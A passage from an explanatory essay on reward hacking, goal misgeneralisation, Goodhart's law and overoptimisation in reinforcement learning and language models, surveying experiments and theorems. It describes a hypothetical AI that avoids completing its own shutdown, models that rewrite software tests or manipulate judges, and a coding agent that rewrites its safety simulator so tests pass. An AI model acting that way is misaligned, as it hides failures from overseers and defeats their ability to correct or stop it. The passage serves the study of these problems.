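Marklund and colleagues describe how agents behaved in two of these games. In Montezuma's Revenge, the player has to use a ladder to get a key needed to complete the level. The agent climbed to the top rung and stayed there. This fits their account, because the game ends once the player completes the level, but an agent can stay on a ladder indefinitely. In Private Eye, the agent walked back and forth below a window where a suspect was hiding instead of jumping up to catch him. Sometimes it jumped but missed, which suggests that the learned reward also gave credit for almost catching him. Marklund and colleagues treat that as a separate problem.

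These failures may have a cause other than human foresight, because the reward models probably learned from the program's comparisons, and the program only adds up points without anticipating anything. Ibarz and colleagues offer another explanation. Learned rewards were less accurate over short intervals, and agents could exploit rewards that came at slightly the wrong time. If a clip shows both the top of the ladder and the key, comparing whole clips does not show which moment earned the points. A means can therefore be rewarded just because it comes shortly before the end.

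The runs with human contractors are better evidence that people reward means. The contractors were told to judge only the outcome visible in each clip, but in Pong and Breakout they prioritised hitting the ball over scoring points. As a result, it was sometimes worth it for the agent to drop the ball to get an easy hit on the restart. The contractors also preferred clips in which the agent seemed to be exploring in particular directions. This produced "reward pits", in which agents repeated the same fruitless behaviour, instead of encouraging exploration.

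Rewarding a means can also be useful. In Beamrider, agents did better with human comparisons than with comparisons generated by a program, probably because the contractors implicitly rewarded helpful steps. The researchers found lasting failures only when they stopped collecting comparisons. If people keep comparing clips during training, they soon see an agent that sits on a ladder and can rank its clips lower.

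### How far does the result reach?

A reward is harder to correct when the results take months to appear. Marklund and colleagues imagine an AI therapist for people with obsessive compulsive disorder. A human therapist may ask a patient to resist washing her hands for a minute, and later for longer. If the AI therapist learns its reward from comparisons of professional transcripts, short periods of resistance will probably earn some reward. A cured patient leaves and brings no further reward, so the AI may earn the most reward by asking for one short period after another. The provider could correct this after noticing it, but the AI might then pursue some other intermediate step.

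Their other hypothetical case concerns an AI system that people want to shut down. If the system gets a reward for each step towards shutting down, it may keep taking such steps and never finish, because it can't collect any reward once it is off. It may therefore avoid shutdown even though shutdown is its task, whereas in the usual argument about instrumental goals, an agent avoids shutdown so that it can complete some other task.

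Marklund and colleagues prove their theorem about slight conflation only for the three-state example and leave a more general theorem to future work. They also consider their definition of conflation too strict for real settings, since a learned reward is unlikely to be an exact mixture of reward and value. They still expect anticipated rewards to strongly influence the learned reward, but nobody has yet worked out how best to define this looser kind of conflation.

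"Severe" here means only the lowest average reward possible in the example. Staying on a ladder in a video game is not a catastrophe. In later work by the same researchers, *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) formally defines catastrophe, and *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) studies when fixed objectives lead to one.

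### When the reward is right

An agent can also learn to pursue a means even when its reward is correct. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) placed agents in mazes containing keys and chests. Opening a chest used up one key and was the only source of reward. The mazes had twice as many chests as keys during training, and twice as many keys as chests in the test.

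Suppose a training maze has 5 keys and 10 chests. Every key is useful, so an agent that only pursues keys, and opens chests when it comes across them, will do well. In a test maze with 10 keys and 5 chests, half the keys are useless. The trained agents still went out of their way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. Sometimes an agent spent the rest of the game trying to reach the pictures of its own keys displayed in a corner of the screen.

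Langosco and colleagues use the term "goal misgeneralisation" for cases where an agent keeps its skills in a new environment but uses them to pursue the wrong goal. If an agent gets stuck against a wall, its skills have failed instead. To distinguish the two formally, they test whether a goal explains an agent's path better than a fixed rule for responding to what is in front of it. In a simple grid, their method gave a probability of 0.9999 that an agent heading for the goal's old location was pursuing a goal, and 0.07 for an agent that got stuck.

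Conflation and goal misgeneralisation can look alike, since the agent on the ladder and the one collecting keys both pursue a means too far. We can tell them apart by checking the reward each agent received in training. The learned reward is wrong because it gives a high score for staying on the ladder. The reward that counts only chests is right, since collecting useless keys scores poorly on it, but the agent has learned to pursue something else.

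Correcting the reward would help the agent on the ladder but not the one collecting keys. That agent needs training environments where wanting keys and wanting chests lead to different behaviour. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) uses mazes with 3 keys and 10 chests, where an agent rewarded for both keys and chests acts much like one rewarded only for chests. With 10 keys and 3 chests, the agent rewarded for both makes long detours for keys and reaches the chests later.

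A few training environments that separate the intended goal from its proxy may be enough to teach an agent the intended goal. In another of Langosco and colleagues' experiments, agents learned to reach a coin that was always at the right-hand end of a level. When the researchers moved the coin, the agents generally ignored it and ran to the end. Putting the coin in a random place in 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. But it is hard to know in advance which goals the training fails to distinguish. A language model's training, for instance, may not distinguish doing a task well from winning the approval of whatever grades the work.

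### Which goal does an agent learn?

Langosco and colleagues expect agents to learn proxies that are easier to learn than the intended goal or that provide more frequent feedback. Keys fit this description, since an agent finds a key before it can open a chest. But it can be hard to identify the goal an agent has learned, even after training. When the researchers made the end wall passable, the coin-seeking agent went straight through it all 114 times that it got there, even though the part of the agent that estimates value gave its highest ratings to states beside the wall. Those ratings alone might have suggested that the agent's goal was to reach the wall.

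In one of their mazes, agents trained to reach a yellow line had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. They usually chose the gem, so colour mattered more than shape. In a larger study, *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents to find objects of a particular colour and shape. They then offered the agents 276 pairs of objects and found that shape usually mattered more than colour.

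The agents' choices were also fairly consistent, although nothing in training required this. Brown and Young scored each object from some of an agent's choices. For about 90% of the remaining pairs, the scores correctly predicted which object the agent would choose more often. So an agent can have something close to a utility function over objects it has never seen, even though nobody chose that function.

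Brown and Young trained some of their agents on one object and then on another. These agents continued to favour features of the first object, even features that the second one lacked. Similarly, if developers reward an intermediate step early in training and later remove the reward, the agent may go on valuing the step. Brown and Young did not test this, and their agents were small networks in simple mazes.

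Thorstad doubts that we can learn much about catastrophic risks from such experiments. He argues that no known case of goal misgeneralisation is nearly as severe as arguments for catastrophe require, and that many cases depend on very simple systems. He points out that any current language model can explain why collecting keys and ignoring chests would be a mistake.

However, being able to explain a mistake does not guarantee avoiding it. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, asked GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small OpenAI model, to find its way across a grid. When a locked door blocked the route, the model always fetched the key and reached the goal. It still picked up the key in 17% of runs after the researchers removed the door, which made the key useless. Of the suboptimal moves, 75% went towards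 the key.

The model's attraction to the useless key was weak. About 97% of its moves were optimal, and it reached the goal in 98.9% of the runs with that key. Some moves would also go towards the key by chance. The bias was clearer when two routes were equally short and one had a key on it. The model picked up the key in about two thirds of runs, and it reached the goal slightly less often than in identical grids without a key (71.4% compared with 75.5%). Thorstad is right that this is far from a catastrophe, but it suggests that a familiar means can attract even a language model when the means is useless.

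### The same mistake in people

A manager whose job is to keep customers happy may come to treat the score on a satisfaction survey as if it were the customers' happiness. Accounting researchers call this surrogation. *Lost in translation* (Choi, Hecht and Tayler, 2012) reports two experiments in which managers were less prone to surrogation when their pay depended on several measures of a strategy instead of one.

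*Surrogation*, a later experimental study, found that managers can start treating a measure as the goal just because it is there, even when their pay does not depend on it. This differs from the case of a manager who chases the survey score to get a bonus, where the cause may simply be a badly chosen reward. The study also found support for the idea that treating the measure as the goal takes less mental effort than keeping the two apart.

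## Why does a good measure go bad when it is optimised hard?

A survey score can stop reflecting how happy customers are once a manager acts on it, even if she knows that the two are different. In a 1975 article on British monetary policy, the economist Charles Goodhart wrote that a statistical regularity usually breaks down when officials try to use it to control the economy. Suppose a central bank notices that inflation follows the growth of a certain kind of bank deposit. It restricts those deposits to keep prices down, and people move their money into accounts it does not count. The deposits shrink but prices keep rising, so deposit growth no longer predicts inflation.

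The better-known wording of Goodhart's law, about measures that become targets, comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, writing about British universities in 1997. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four processes, which often occur together, although Strathern's wording suggests only one. Money as a measure of wellbeing can fail in all four ways.

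### Four ways for money to mislead

Suppose a government cares about wellbeing but tracks income, because its better-paid citizens tend to be happier. To find its happiest citizens, it picks the thousand with the highest incomes. Income depends partly on factors associated with wellbeing, such as good health, and partly on factors that are not, such as having bought the right shares. Choosing people by income selects for both, so the thousand will be happier than average but less happy than you would expect from their incomes. Manheim and Garrabrant call this regressional Goodhart and consider it unavoidable with any inexact measure.

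Extremal Goodhart occurs when the highest scores lie outside the range where the measure proved reliable. For example, a straight line fitted to wellbeing against income for people earning between $20,000 and $100,000 may predict that a billionaire is ecstatic. The prediction can fail because the line is only an approximation. If wellbeing grows with the logarithm of income, a straight line fits well over a narrow range and badly beyond it. The prediction can also fail because extreme wealth introduces new influences on wellbeing. Billionaires may have to worry about kidnappers, for example, and data on ordinary earners would not reveal this.

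So far the government has only chosen among people as they are. Causal Goodhart arises when it intervenes. Perhaps happy people have more energy, so they work longer hours and earn more. A law that makes everyone work longer hours will then raise incomes without making anyone happier. Or perhaps good health raises both income and wellbeing. If the government makes everyone healthy, wellbeing improves, but the remaining differences in income have other causes, so income is a worse guide to who is happy. The government could also add a zero to every banknote, which would raise both incomes and prices tenfold.

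Adversarial Goodhart occurs when someone else with different aims exploits the measure. If the government pays mayors a bonus for raising the average income in their towns, a mayor can earn it by driving poor families into the next town. Manheim and Garrabrant call this a cobra effect, after a story, possibly untrue, that British officials in colonial India paid for dead cobras and people responded by breeding them. The problem can also arise without a bonus. A company that knows the government copies the policies of its richest towns can build its factories in towns whose policies it likes, so that the government copies those policies elsewhere.

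### How much of a high score is real?

To see what selection does, write the measure as the goal plus a discrepancy:

M = G + ξ.

Here M is income, G is wellbeing, and ξ (the Greek letter xi) is the difference between them, with all three on a common scale. Suppose G and ξ are independent and each follows a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with an average of 0 and a variance of 1. Someone with a measured score of 4 then has an expected goal of 2, because the two parts of the sum behave identically and each accounts for half of it on average. For independent normal variables that average 0, the general formula is

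E[G | M = m] = m × Var(G) / (Var(G) + Var(ξ)).

Selection still helps in this case. The top 1% of scorers have an average goal of about 1.9, and the top one in a million have an average goal of about 3.5. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of open problems in the theory of agents, suggests that regressional Goodhart is the easiest kind to beat, because we can use Bayes' rule to lower our expectations. This correction can also change which of two candidates ranks higher. A score of 4 on a less reliable measure, with a discrepancy variance of 3, implies an expected goal of only 1, whereas a score of 3 on the original measure implies 1.5.

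The measure becomes less informative near the top. The correlation between M and G is 0.71 in the whole population but only 0.30 among the top 1%. Those people have similar scores, and the small differences between those scores are weak evidence about their goals.

### When extreme scores are nearly all error

These results depend on the tails of the distributions, which describe how often extreme values occur. The normal distribution has a light tail, so if the goal's value follows a standard normal distribution, it exceeds 10 only about once in 10²³ draws. Suppose the discrepancy has a heavier tail, never falling below 1 and exceeding any larger number x with probability 1/x³. It exceeds 10 once in a thousand draws, so nearly every score far above 10 is due to the discrepancy.

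| Measured score | Expected goal with the normal discrepancy | Expected goal with the heavy-tailed discrepancy |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 1.4 |
| 10 | 5 | 0.4 |
| 100 | 50 | 0.04 |

The heavy-tailed discrepancy actually has the smaller variance, 0.75 compared with 1. It does more damage because it is usually small and occasionally enormous.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that selection becomes useless in the limit under the following conditions:

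- The goal and the discrepancy are independent, and the goal has a finite average.
- The discrepancy is subexponential, which means that for large x, the sum of two independent draws exceeds x about twice as often as a single draw does.
- The goal's tail is sufficiently lighter, so that tᵖ × P(G > t) / P(ξ > t) approaches 0 for some p greater than 1.

As the threshold for selection rises, the average goal value of those selected can return to the average of the whole population. But it provably grows without limit if the goal has a finite average and no upper limit, and P(ξ > t + 1) / P(ξ > t) approaches 0.

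In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) ask whether the measure and the goal stay correlated among top scorers, meaning those whose measure exceeds some threshold. They call Goodhart's law weak if this correlation is near zero and strong if it is negative. The weak form occurs when the goal is spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the discrepancy (the measure minus the goal) follows an exponential distribution. If the discrepancy averages 0.2, the top scorers' average goal value rises from 0.5 to 0.81 as the threshold rises to 1, and raising the threshold further does not change it. This is because, however much discrepancy a top scorer needs to reach the threshold, an exponential variable that exceeds that amount does so by 0.2 on average, so scoring further above the threshold does not indicate a higher goal value.

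The strong form occurs when the goal is still spread evenly between 0 and 1 but the discrepancy follows a power law. Its probability density is proportional to x⁻ᵝ above some minimum, where β must be greater than 3 and, for technical reasons, not exactly 4. Under a power law, options that need a larger discrepancy to reach the threshold also tend to exceed it by more. Suppose β is 3.5 and the threshold is 2. Options with a goal of 0 that reach the threshold have an average score of 3.33, while those with a goal of 1 average only 2.67. As the threshold rises, the average goal improves at first and then falls back towards 0.5, so extreme selection is worse than moderate selection but no worse than choosing at random.

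If the goal and the discrepancy follow power laws with exponents γ and β, both greater than 3, the one with the thicker tail determines how the goal correlates with the measure among top scorers. The correlation approaches 1 if γ is less than β, because the goal then has the thicker tail, and eventually becomes negative if γ is greater than β.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang give a rough warning for cases where the goal is evenly spread and the discrepancy between measure and goal is thick-tailed. Even if the measure has a correlation of 0.99 with the goal, selecting fewer than the top 14% may be counterproductive. Selecting the top 1% safely would require a correlation of about 0.99995. This is not a general rule, because in their example with two power laws the problem appears only under much harder selection.

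### When the error depends on the goal

These results all assume that the discrepancy is independent of the goal. In practice the two may be linked, for instance if people get very rich by giving up sleep, friends and holidays. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) drops this assumption and defines four outcomes by what happens as the selection threshold rises.

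| Outcome | Correlation among those selected | Average goal of those selected |
|---|---|---|
| No Goodhart | stays above 0 | approaches the highest possible value |
| Benign | approaches 0 | approaches the highest possible value |
| Weak | no condition | stays below some level short of the highest possible value |
| Strong | no condition | approaches the lowest possible value |

The two papers use "strong" differently. In the power-law example where the average goal falls back to 0.5, Goodhart's law is strong by the 2024 definition but only weak by the 2025 one. The 2025 definitions also overlap. With independent normal variables, the correlation stays positive while approaching zero, which satisfies the definitions in both of the first two rows.

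Majka and El-Mhamdi prove that normal variables give the benign outcome even when they are linked, as long as the goal has a larger variance than the discrepancy. If the variances are a and b and the covariance is c, the average goal among scores above a high threshold m is approximately

m × (a + c) / (a + b + 2c).

The condition on the variances matters because it guarantees that a + c is positive. Without it, we could have a = 1, b = 4 and c = −1.5, so a measured score of 4 would imply an expected goal of −1. But a + c is also the covariance between the measure and the goal, so if it is negative, people with higher incomes are less happy on average throughout the population. The government could discover this before using the measure.

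A heavy-tailed discrepancy can do damage that is harder to foresee. In their example of strong Goodhart, the goal follows an exponential distribution with an average of 1, and large discrepancies occur mainly when the goal is low. In one version,

P(ξ > x | G = g) = e^(−g(x² − 1)) for x ≥ 1.

The average goal among scores above a high threshold m is then about 1/m². For scores above 20 it is about 0.0025, compared with 1 for the whole population. Surprisingly, the average goal falls faster in this family of examples when the discrepancy has a lighter power-law tail.

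El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct an even worse case, in which the goal has no lower limit. The discrepancy between the measure and the goal averages zero and has the same variance at every level of the goal, but its tail is thicker where the goal's value is lower. As selection on the measure becomes stricter, the average value of the goal falls towards minus infinity. Checking the average and spread of the measure's error at each level of the goal would not reveal the problem.

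They also simulated an algorithm that recommends content to a user whose tastes drift towards whatever she has already seen. The measure estimated how satisfied she would be but underestimated this drift. Across 100,000 versions of the algorithm, the measure had a correlation of 0.8 with her true satisfaction. The best version for the user had a true score of 56,539, while the version that did best on the measure had a true score of only 986. The model is deliberately simple, but it shows how a measure can work well across ordinary options and fail badly on the one it ranks highest.

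Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in the scores of two open-source reward models, programs trained to predict people's ratings of a language model's answers. The scores mostly looked close to normal, which suggests light-tailed errors. But they think the errors probably depend on the quality of the answer, so their reassuring theorem does not apply directly. They add that future sources of reward could be heavy-tailed, as many real-world quantities are.

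### Is any proxy safe to optimise?

A developer might hope to find a proxy that never misleads, however hard an agent pushes on it. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, made this idea precise. They define reward hacking as what happens when optimising an imperfect proxy leads to poor performance on the true reward. Let J₁(π) and J₂(π) be the total rewards that two reward functions lead us to expect from a policy π, with later rewards discounted as usual. The pair is hackable, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains two policies π and π′ such that

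J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

A proxy and a true reward form an unhackable pair if moving to a policy with a higher proxy score can never lower the true reward, though it may leave the true reward unchanged.

"Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking" gives the example of a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each with a true reward of 1. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms, which has a higher true reward. A proxy that gives 1 each for the attic and the bedroom is unhackable if the robot can't partly clean a room. Any plan that scores higher on this proxy cleans at least one more of the rewarded rooms, so its true reward is no lower even if the robot skips the kitchen.

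The proxy is no longer safe if the robot can act at random. Always cleaning just the attic earns a proxy reward of 1 and a true reward of 1. Cleaning the kitchen every time and the attic 90% of the time earns a proxy reward of 0.9 but a true reward of 1.9. By adjusting probabilities, the robot can give up a little of what the proxy rewards and gain a lot of what the proxy ignores.

Skalse and colleagues prove a similar result for every environment with finitely many states and actions. Their theorem applies to any set of policies that contains an open set, which roughly means a policy together with all small changes to its action probabilities. When neither reward function gives every policy in the set the same score, the pair is unhackable only if both functions rank all the policies in exactly the same order. The theorem still applies if only nearly optimal or nearly deterministic policies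 are considered, because those sets also contain open sets.

The prospects for an unhackable proxy are better with a finite set of policies. Skalse and colleagues stated that a useful unhackable proxy with a different ranking always exists if at least two of the policies behave differently. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects this condition by requiring that the policies, plotted by how often each takes each action in each state, do not all lie on one line. A set of only two policies always fails this requirement, and a proxy can only rank them as the true reward does, reverse them or tie them.

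The definition is strict, as Skalse and colleagues admit. Unhackability guarantees that no hacking will occur, but a pair counts as hackable even if the only problem is a policy that the agent would never find. For example, a robot learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to solve climate change along the way, so it hardly matters that its reward function would give it no credit for doing so.

*Correlated Proxies* (2024) gives a more practical definition of reward hacking. It starts from a base policy, such as typical human driving, under which the proxy and the true reward are correlated. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy. If a driving program improved on human drivers and then lost half its gains, that would not be reward hacking under this definition, although a developer would still want to know when the losses began.

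### The overoptimisation curve

To find that point, researchers need to compare the proxy with the true reward as optimisation pressure rises, but human ratings are too expensive to collect at every step. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) therefore replaced the human raters with a large "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a neural network. They labelled 100,000 pairs of answers with the gold model and trained smaller proxy models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on those labels. Then they optimised a language model against each proxy and tracked the proxy and gold scores.

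"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" tests two ways of optimising a language model's answers against a proxy. In best-of-n sampling, the model writes n answers and the one with the highest proxy score is selected. In reinforcement learning, training changes the model itself. The paper uses KL divergence to measure how far each method moves the answers from those of the original model. KL divergence is the average, over the optimised system's answers, of the logarithm of how many times more likely that system is than the original to give each answer. If it is 100 times more likely to give every answer it now gives, the divergence is ln 100, or about 4.6. For best-of-n sampling, the divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n.

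The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, the gold scores fitted these curves:

- best-of-n sampling: R = d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β ln d)

The constants α and β depend on the proxy and the method. Roughly, α describes the early gains and β how quickly they turn into losses. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β). If α were 1 and β were 0.2, the gold score would peak at 1.25 at d = 2.5, which corresponds to choosing among about 1,400 answers, and fall back to 0 at d = 5. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000.

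Larger proxies and more training data improved gold scores. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. A larger language model gained less from optimisation because it started with a higher gold score, but its score peaked at nearly the same divergence.

If the errors are independent and normal, regressional Goodhart cannot explain these curves, because the expected gold score would rise whenever the proxy score did. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in gold score mainly to extremal Goodhart. For example, if longer answers were usually better in the training data, a proxy may learn to reward length and keep rewarding it after extra words stop helping.

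Overoptimisation can happen even without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) examines methods that train a language model directly on people's preferences. The formula for overoptimisation in reinforcement learning also fitted these results, with GPT-4's judgements used in place of the gold score.

### What newer models do

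Developers now often train models on open-ended tasks by having another language model grade each answer against a rubric, a list of criteria such as "well organised". In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B, a fairly small model, this way. GPT-4o mini graded its answers during training. Every 20 steps, Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger model, graded its answers to a separate set of questions.

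On medical questions, the scores given by Claude and GPT-4o mini both rose until about step 240, when Claude's peaked at 31.2%. By step 600, Claude's score had fallen to about 28%, while GPT-4o mini's had climbed to 72%. On science questions, Claude's score fell from 67.5% to about 46%. Harsher grading alone could explain why Claude's scores were consistently lower, but not why they fell while GPT-4o mini's rose. Claude's grading errors could still have changed as the answers did, so Yang and colleagues also examined the answers and found that they had become more alike and followed templates.

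In another experiment, the damage was larger and started earlier. *Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a legal reasoning model that lost 43 percentage points of accuracy in training. Of 320 test questions, it went from right to wrong on 141 and from wrong to right on 4. Its answers grew by 86 words and contained more citations and legal jargon. Accuracy on a smaller test set fell early in training, from 50% at step 15 to 33% at step 45, while the proxy reward rose.

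Such a decline without an earlier improvement does not fit the classic curve. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) reports that Khalaf and colleagues found four possible shapes for the curve in 2025: steady improvement, a rise followed by a fall, an immediate decline, and a decline followed by improvement. A proxy can also be wrong without doing harm. For example, a proxy that adds the same constant to every true score still gives the best answer the highest score.

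Updating the proxy during training does not necessarily stop the decline. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026) describes a proxy that learned to predict only an expert model's numerical scores. Each update realigned the proxy with the expert, but the model being trained over-optimised it again within 200 steps. A proxy that also learned from the expert's written comments was much more robust.

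How much pressure a proxy can take also depends on how much data went into it. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the 2022 design with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons. Their theory implies that the achievable gain grows roughly as

√min(ln N, K),

where N is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence that the developer allows. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles ln N, so it raises the achievable gain by only about 41%. It also suggests that K should grow in proportion to ln N, since a smaller K wastes data and a larger one risks over-optimisation. The predicted dependence on N explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gold scores for the smallest proxy. A formula using ln N without the square root did almost as well, at 99.0%, so the experiment supports slow growth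 more firmly than the exact formula.

Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, argue that nobody can locate the breaking point in advance for general-purpose AI, so developers should limit how far they optimise it. They also consider strong Goodhart the plausible default, because the gap between what developers want and what a system learns is unlikely to meet the conditions for a milder outcome. The mathematics shows that strong Goodhart is possible, but not how common it is, and light-tailed reward models are some evidence against treating it as the default. Their claim about the breaking point is harder to answer, because researchers can find that point when they have a gold score, but for most of what people want from general-purpose AI, the best available gold score is another proxy.

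Gao and colleagues also warned that their curves might no longer hold once models could manipulate the proxy, which they thought the models of 2022 were too weak to do. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) lists manipulating a judge and rewriting software tests among the known forms of reward hacking. An agent that can rewrite its test can get a perfect score in one step, even if the curve was smooth until then.

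## What happens to the goods a measure leaves out, and can the damage be limited?

A measure can do harm even if it is accurate and nobody tampers with it, because it leaves something out. Suppose a program controls a valley's water supply, and its developers reward it only for irrigating crops. Even if it measures the crops perfectly, it may drain the reservoir that the village relies on for drinking water.

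*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a situation in which people care about several goods that depend on the same limited resources, but an agent's objective includes only some of those goods.

### Two goods and one reservoir

Let a be the water that goes to the crops and b the water that goes to the village, with a + b = 10. The true utility is ln a + ln b, so each extra unit of water to either one adds less utility than the one before. The program maximises only ln a.

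| Crops (a) | Village (b) | Proxy: ln a | True utility: ln a + ln b |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 0 | 2.20 |
| 5 | 5 | 1.61 | 3.22 |
| 9 | 1 | 2.20 | 2.20 |
| 9.9 | 0.1 | 2.29 | −0.01 |
| 9.999 | 0.001 | 2.30 | −4.61 |

If the program starts with 1 unit for the crops, raising the proxy also raises true utility until the split is even. True utility then falls, and at 9 units it is back to its starting value. In the last step of the table, the proxy rises by only 0.01 while true utility falls by 4.6. Even before that step, an extra drop of water would have added about a hundred times as much utility in the village as on the crops, but the objective did not count the village's utility.

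This is not the statistical problem of extreme scores, because the proxy contains no random error. The damage comes from the shared budget.

### When does the damage have no limit?

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume that people always want more of every good, that the agent always wants more of the goods in its objective, and that every good uses up some of the shared resources. The agent keeps raising its proxy towards the highest possible value. They prove that true utility eventually falls below any level we care to name if two conditions hold:

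- For every utility level u, the possible states with a utility of at least u form a compact set. Loosely, this means that changing the world too much in any direction makes it either impossible or bad.
- At least one good that the objective does not mention can fall low enough.

The reservoir meets both conditions if we measure each good by its logarithm, because ln b falls without limit as b approaches 0. If the law guaranteed the village 1 unit, the second condition would fail, and the worst result would be ln 9 + ln 1 = 2.20, which is worse than an even split but far from disastrous.

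The first condition fails when one good can fully replace another. If a and b were the amounts of water given to two identical fields, and true utility were a + b, true utility would stay at 10 however the program divided the water. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that the condition is necessary as well as sufficient. Without it, some proxies can rise forever while true utility keeps returning to an acceptable level.

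Their example is a content recommendation platform. People care about its advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community wellbeing, all of which compete for users' limited attention. Total utility ends up lower than it was at the start, whichever two of these the platform rewards.

### Why objectives have gaps

Listing every good that matters would help, but Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, argue that gaps are largely unavoidable. They compare reward functions to contracts, which economists and lawyers have long known to be incomplete. Drafters cannot foresee everything that might happen, and covering even what they do foresee may cost too much. They also leave out terms that no court could check. Developers face similar limits, since they may not know how to turn a good such as courtesy on the road into a reward.

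Economists have found that rewarding the measurable part of a job as strongly as possible can be a mistake. Teachers paid by their pupils' test scores will spend less time on creative problem-solving, so a fixed salary may be better. Paying mechanics for each completed repair encourages them to recommend repairs that customers don't need. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suggest that a self-driving car may likewise need a weaker reward for speed so that it leaves room for other drivers.

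A weaker reward limits the damage by reducing optimisation pressure, but the agent also achieves less than it could. How much less we should accept depends partly on how bad the result of full optimisation would be.

### Objectives that score only outcomes

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund and colleagues study objectives that score an agent only by the outcome it brings about. Such an objective lets a developer reward an agent for curing cancer without knowing how to cure it, but it limits the agent's methods only through their effects on the outcome. An objective that rewards an agent for imitating people instead judges the actions themselves.

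Marklund and colleagues define catastrophe using two baselines. One is the best expected result of a policy chosen with no information about the environment or what people want. For example, a humanoid robot controlled by an untrained neural network will probably fall over and lie there, which is useless but harmless. They call this baseline the contemporary value because it represents the situation before anyone has deployed a capable AI system.

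The other baseline, which Marklund and colleagues call the primordial value, is the best expected result of an agent that knows the environment perfectly but maximises a reward function unrelated to what people want. A superintelligent robot like this might rearrange the world beyond recognition. Marklund and colleagues expect the primordial value to be far lower than the contemporary value. Performance is catastrophic if it falls below a threshold somewhere between the two.

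They imagine a coding agent that maintains the software of an electricity grid and is rewarded for avoiding outages and passing simulated safety tests. Most outages happen because equipment shuts down to protect itself, so the agent loosens the safety limits and rewrites the simulator to keep the tests passing. These changes make a serious blackout much more likely. An incompetent agent could not have caused this, because nobody would have accepted its changes to the code.

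### How much must a safe proxy tell the agent?

The developers could forbid changes to the simulator, but the agent might then find another loophole. Marklund and colleagues therefore ask how much information about people's true reward function a proxy must contain before a highly capable agent can safely maximise it. They measure this in bits, where one bit answers a yes-or-no question whose answers are equally likely. Their lower bound is

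bits ≥ D(t, q)/p,

where

D(t, q) = t log₂(t/q) + (1 − t) log₂((1 − t)/(1 − q)).

Here t is the safety threshold, and q is the primordial value plus half the standard deviation of the reward at that baseline. An outcome's attainability is the probability that a capable agent could bring it about, averaged over the environments the agent might face. The highest attainability of any outcome is p.

If t is 0.5 and q is 0.001, D is about 4 bits. If even the most attainable outcome is available only one time in a million, the proxy needs at least 4 million bits. We divide by p because the developers fix the proxy before the agent learns what is possible. The agent probably can't reach any one good outcome, so the proxy has to approve good outcomes for many possible situations.

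Four million bits is only half a megabyte, which is not much data for a modern AI developer. Marklund and colleagues suggest a far larger figure for the coding agent. Describing one outcome, a complete record of future prompts, data and logs, might take terabytes, and the contingency plan might need millions or billions of outcomes.

This estimate seems hasty. It may take terabytes to describe one outcome completely, but if one outcome in a thousand is safe, about ten bits are enough to pick out a safe one. Terabytes would be needed only if safe outcomes were so rare that finding one took nearly as much information as describing it. Safe outcomes may be that rare among all conceivable arrangements of the world, since most of these would kill us, but the theorem does not establish this.

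### Do the assumptions hold?

The theorem assumes that the rewards of different outcomes are independent, so an agent that learns one blackout is bad learns nothing about other blackouts. Marklund and colleagues relax this by grouping outcomes into kinds, where all outcomes of the same kind have the same reward. The bound keeps its form, but p becomes the attainability of the most attainable kind. They argue that p could still be tiny, since similar outcomes tend to be possible or impossible together. But if the agent can nearly always bring about some broad kind of outcome, p is close to 1 and the bound shrinks to D.

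The theorem also assumes that what people want is unrelated to what is attainable. This is doubtful because people have already arranged the world to suit themselves, as when engineers built the power grid so that keeping the lights on would be easy.

The most important assumption is that the agent maximises a fixed objective with full knowledge of its environment. No current system does this. Developers usually stop training early and then freeze the model, and a frozen model is not explicitly maximising anything when people use it. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge that it might still behave as if it were, and they leave open when frozen systems are safe. Their theorem therefore describes a limit that agents may approach as they become more capable, but it does not show how close any existing system is to that limit. It is still a good reason not to give a very capable agent a fixed objective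 and leave it alone.

### Why limited capability can help

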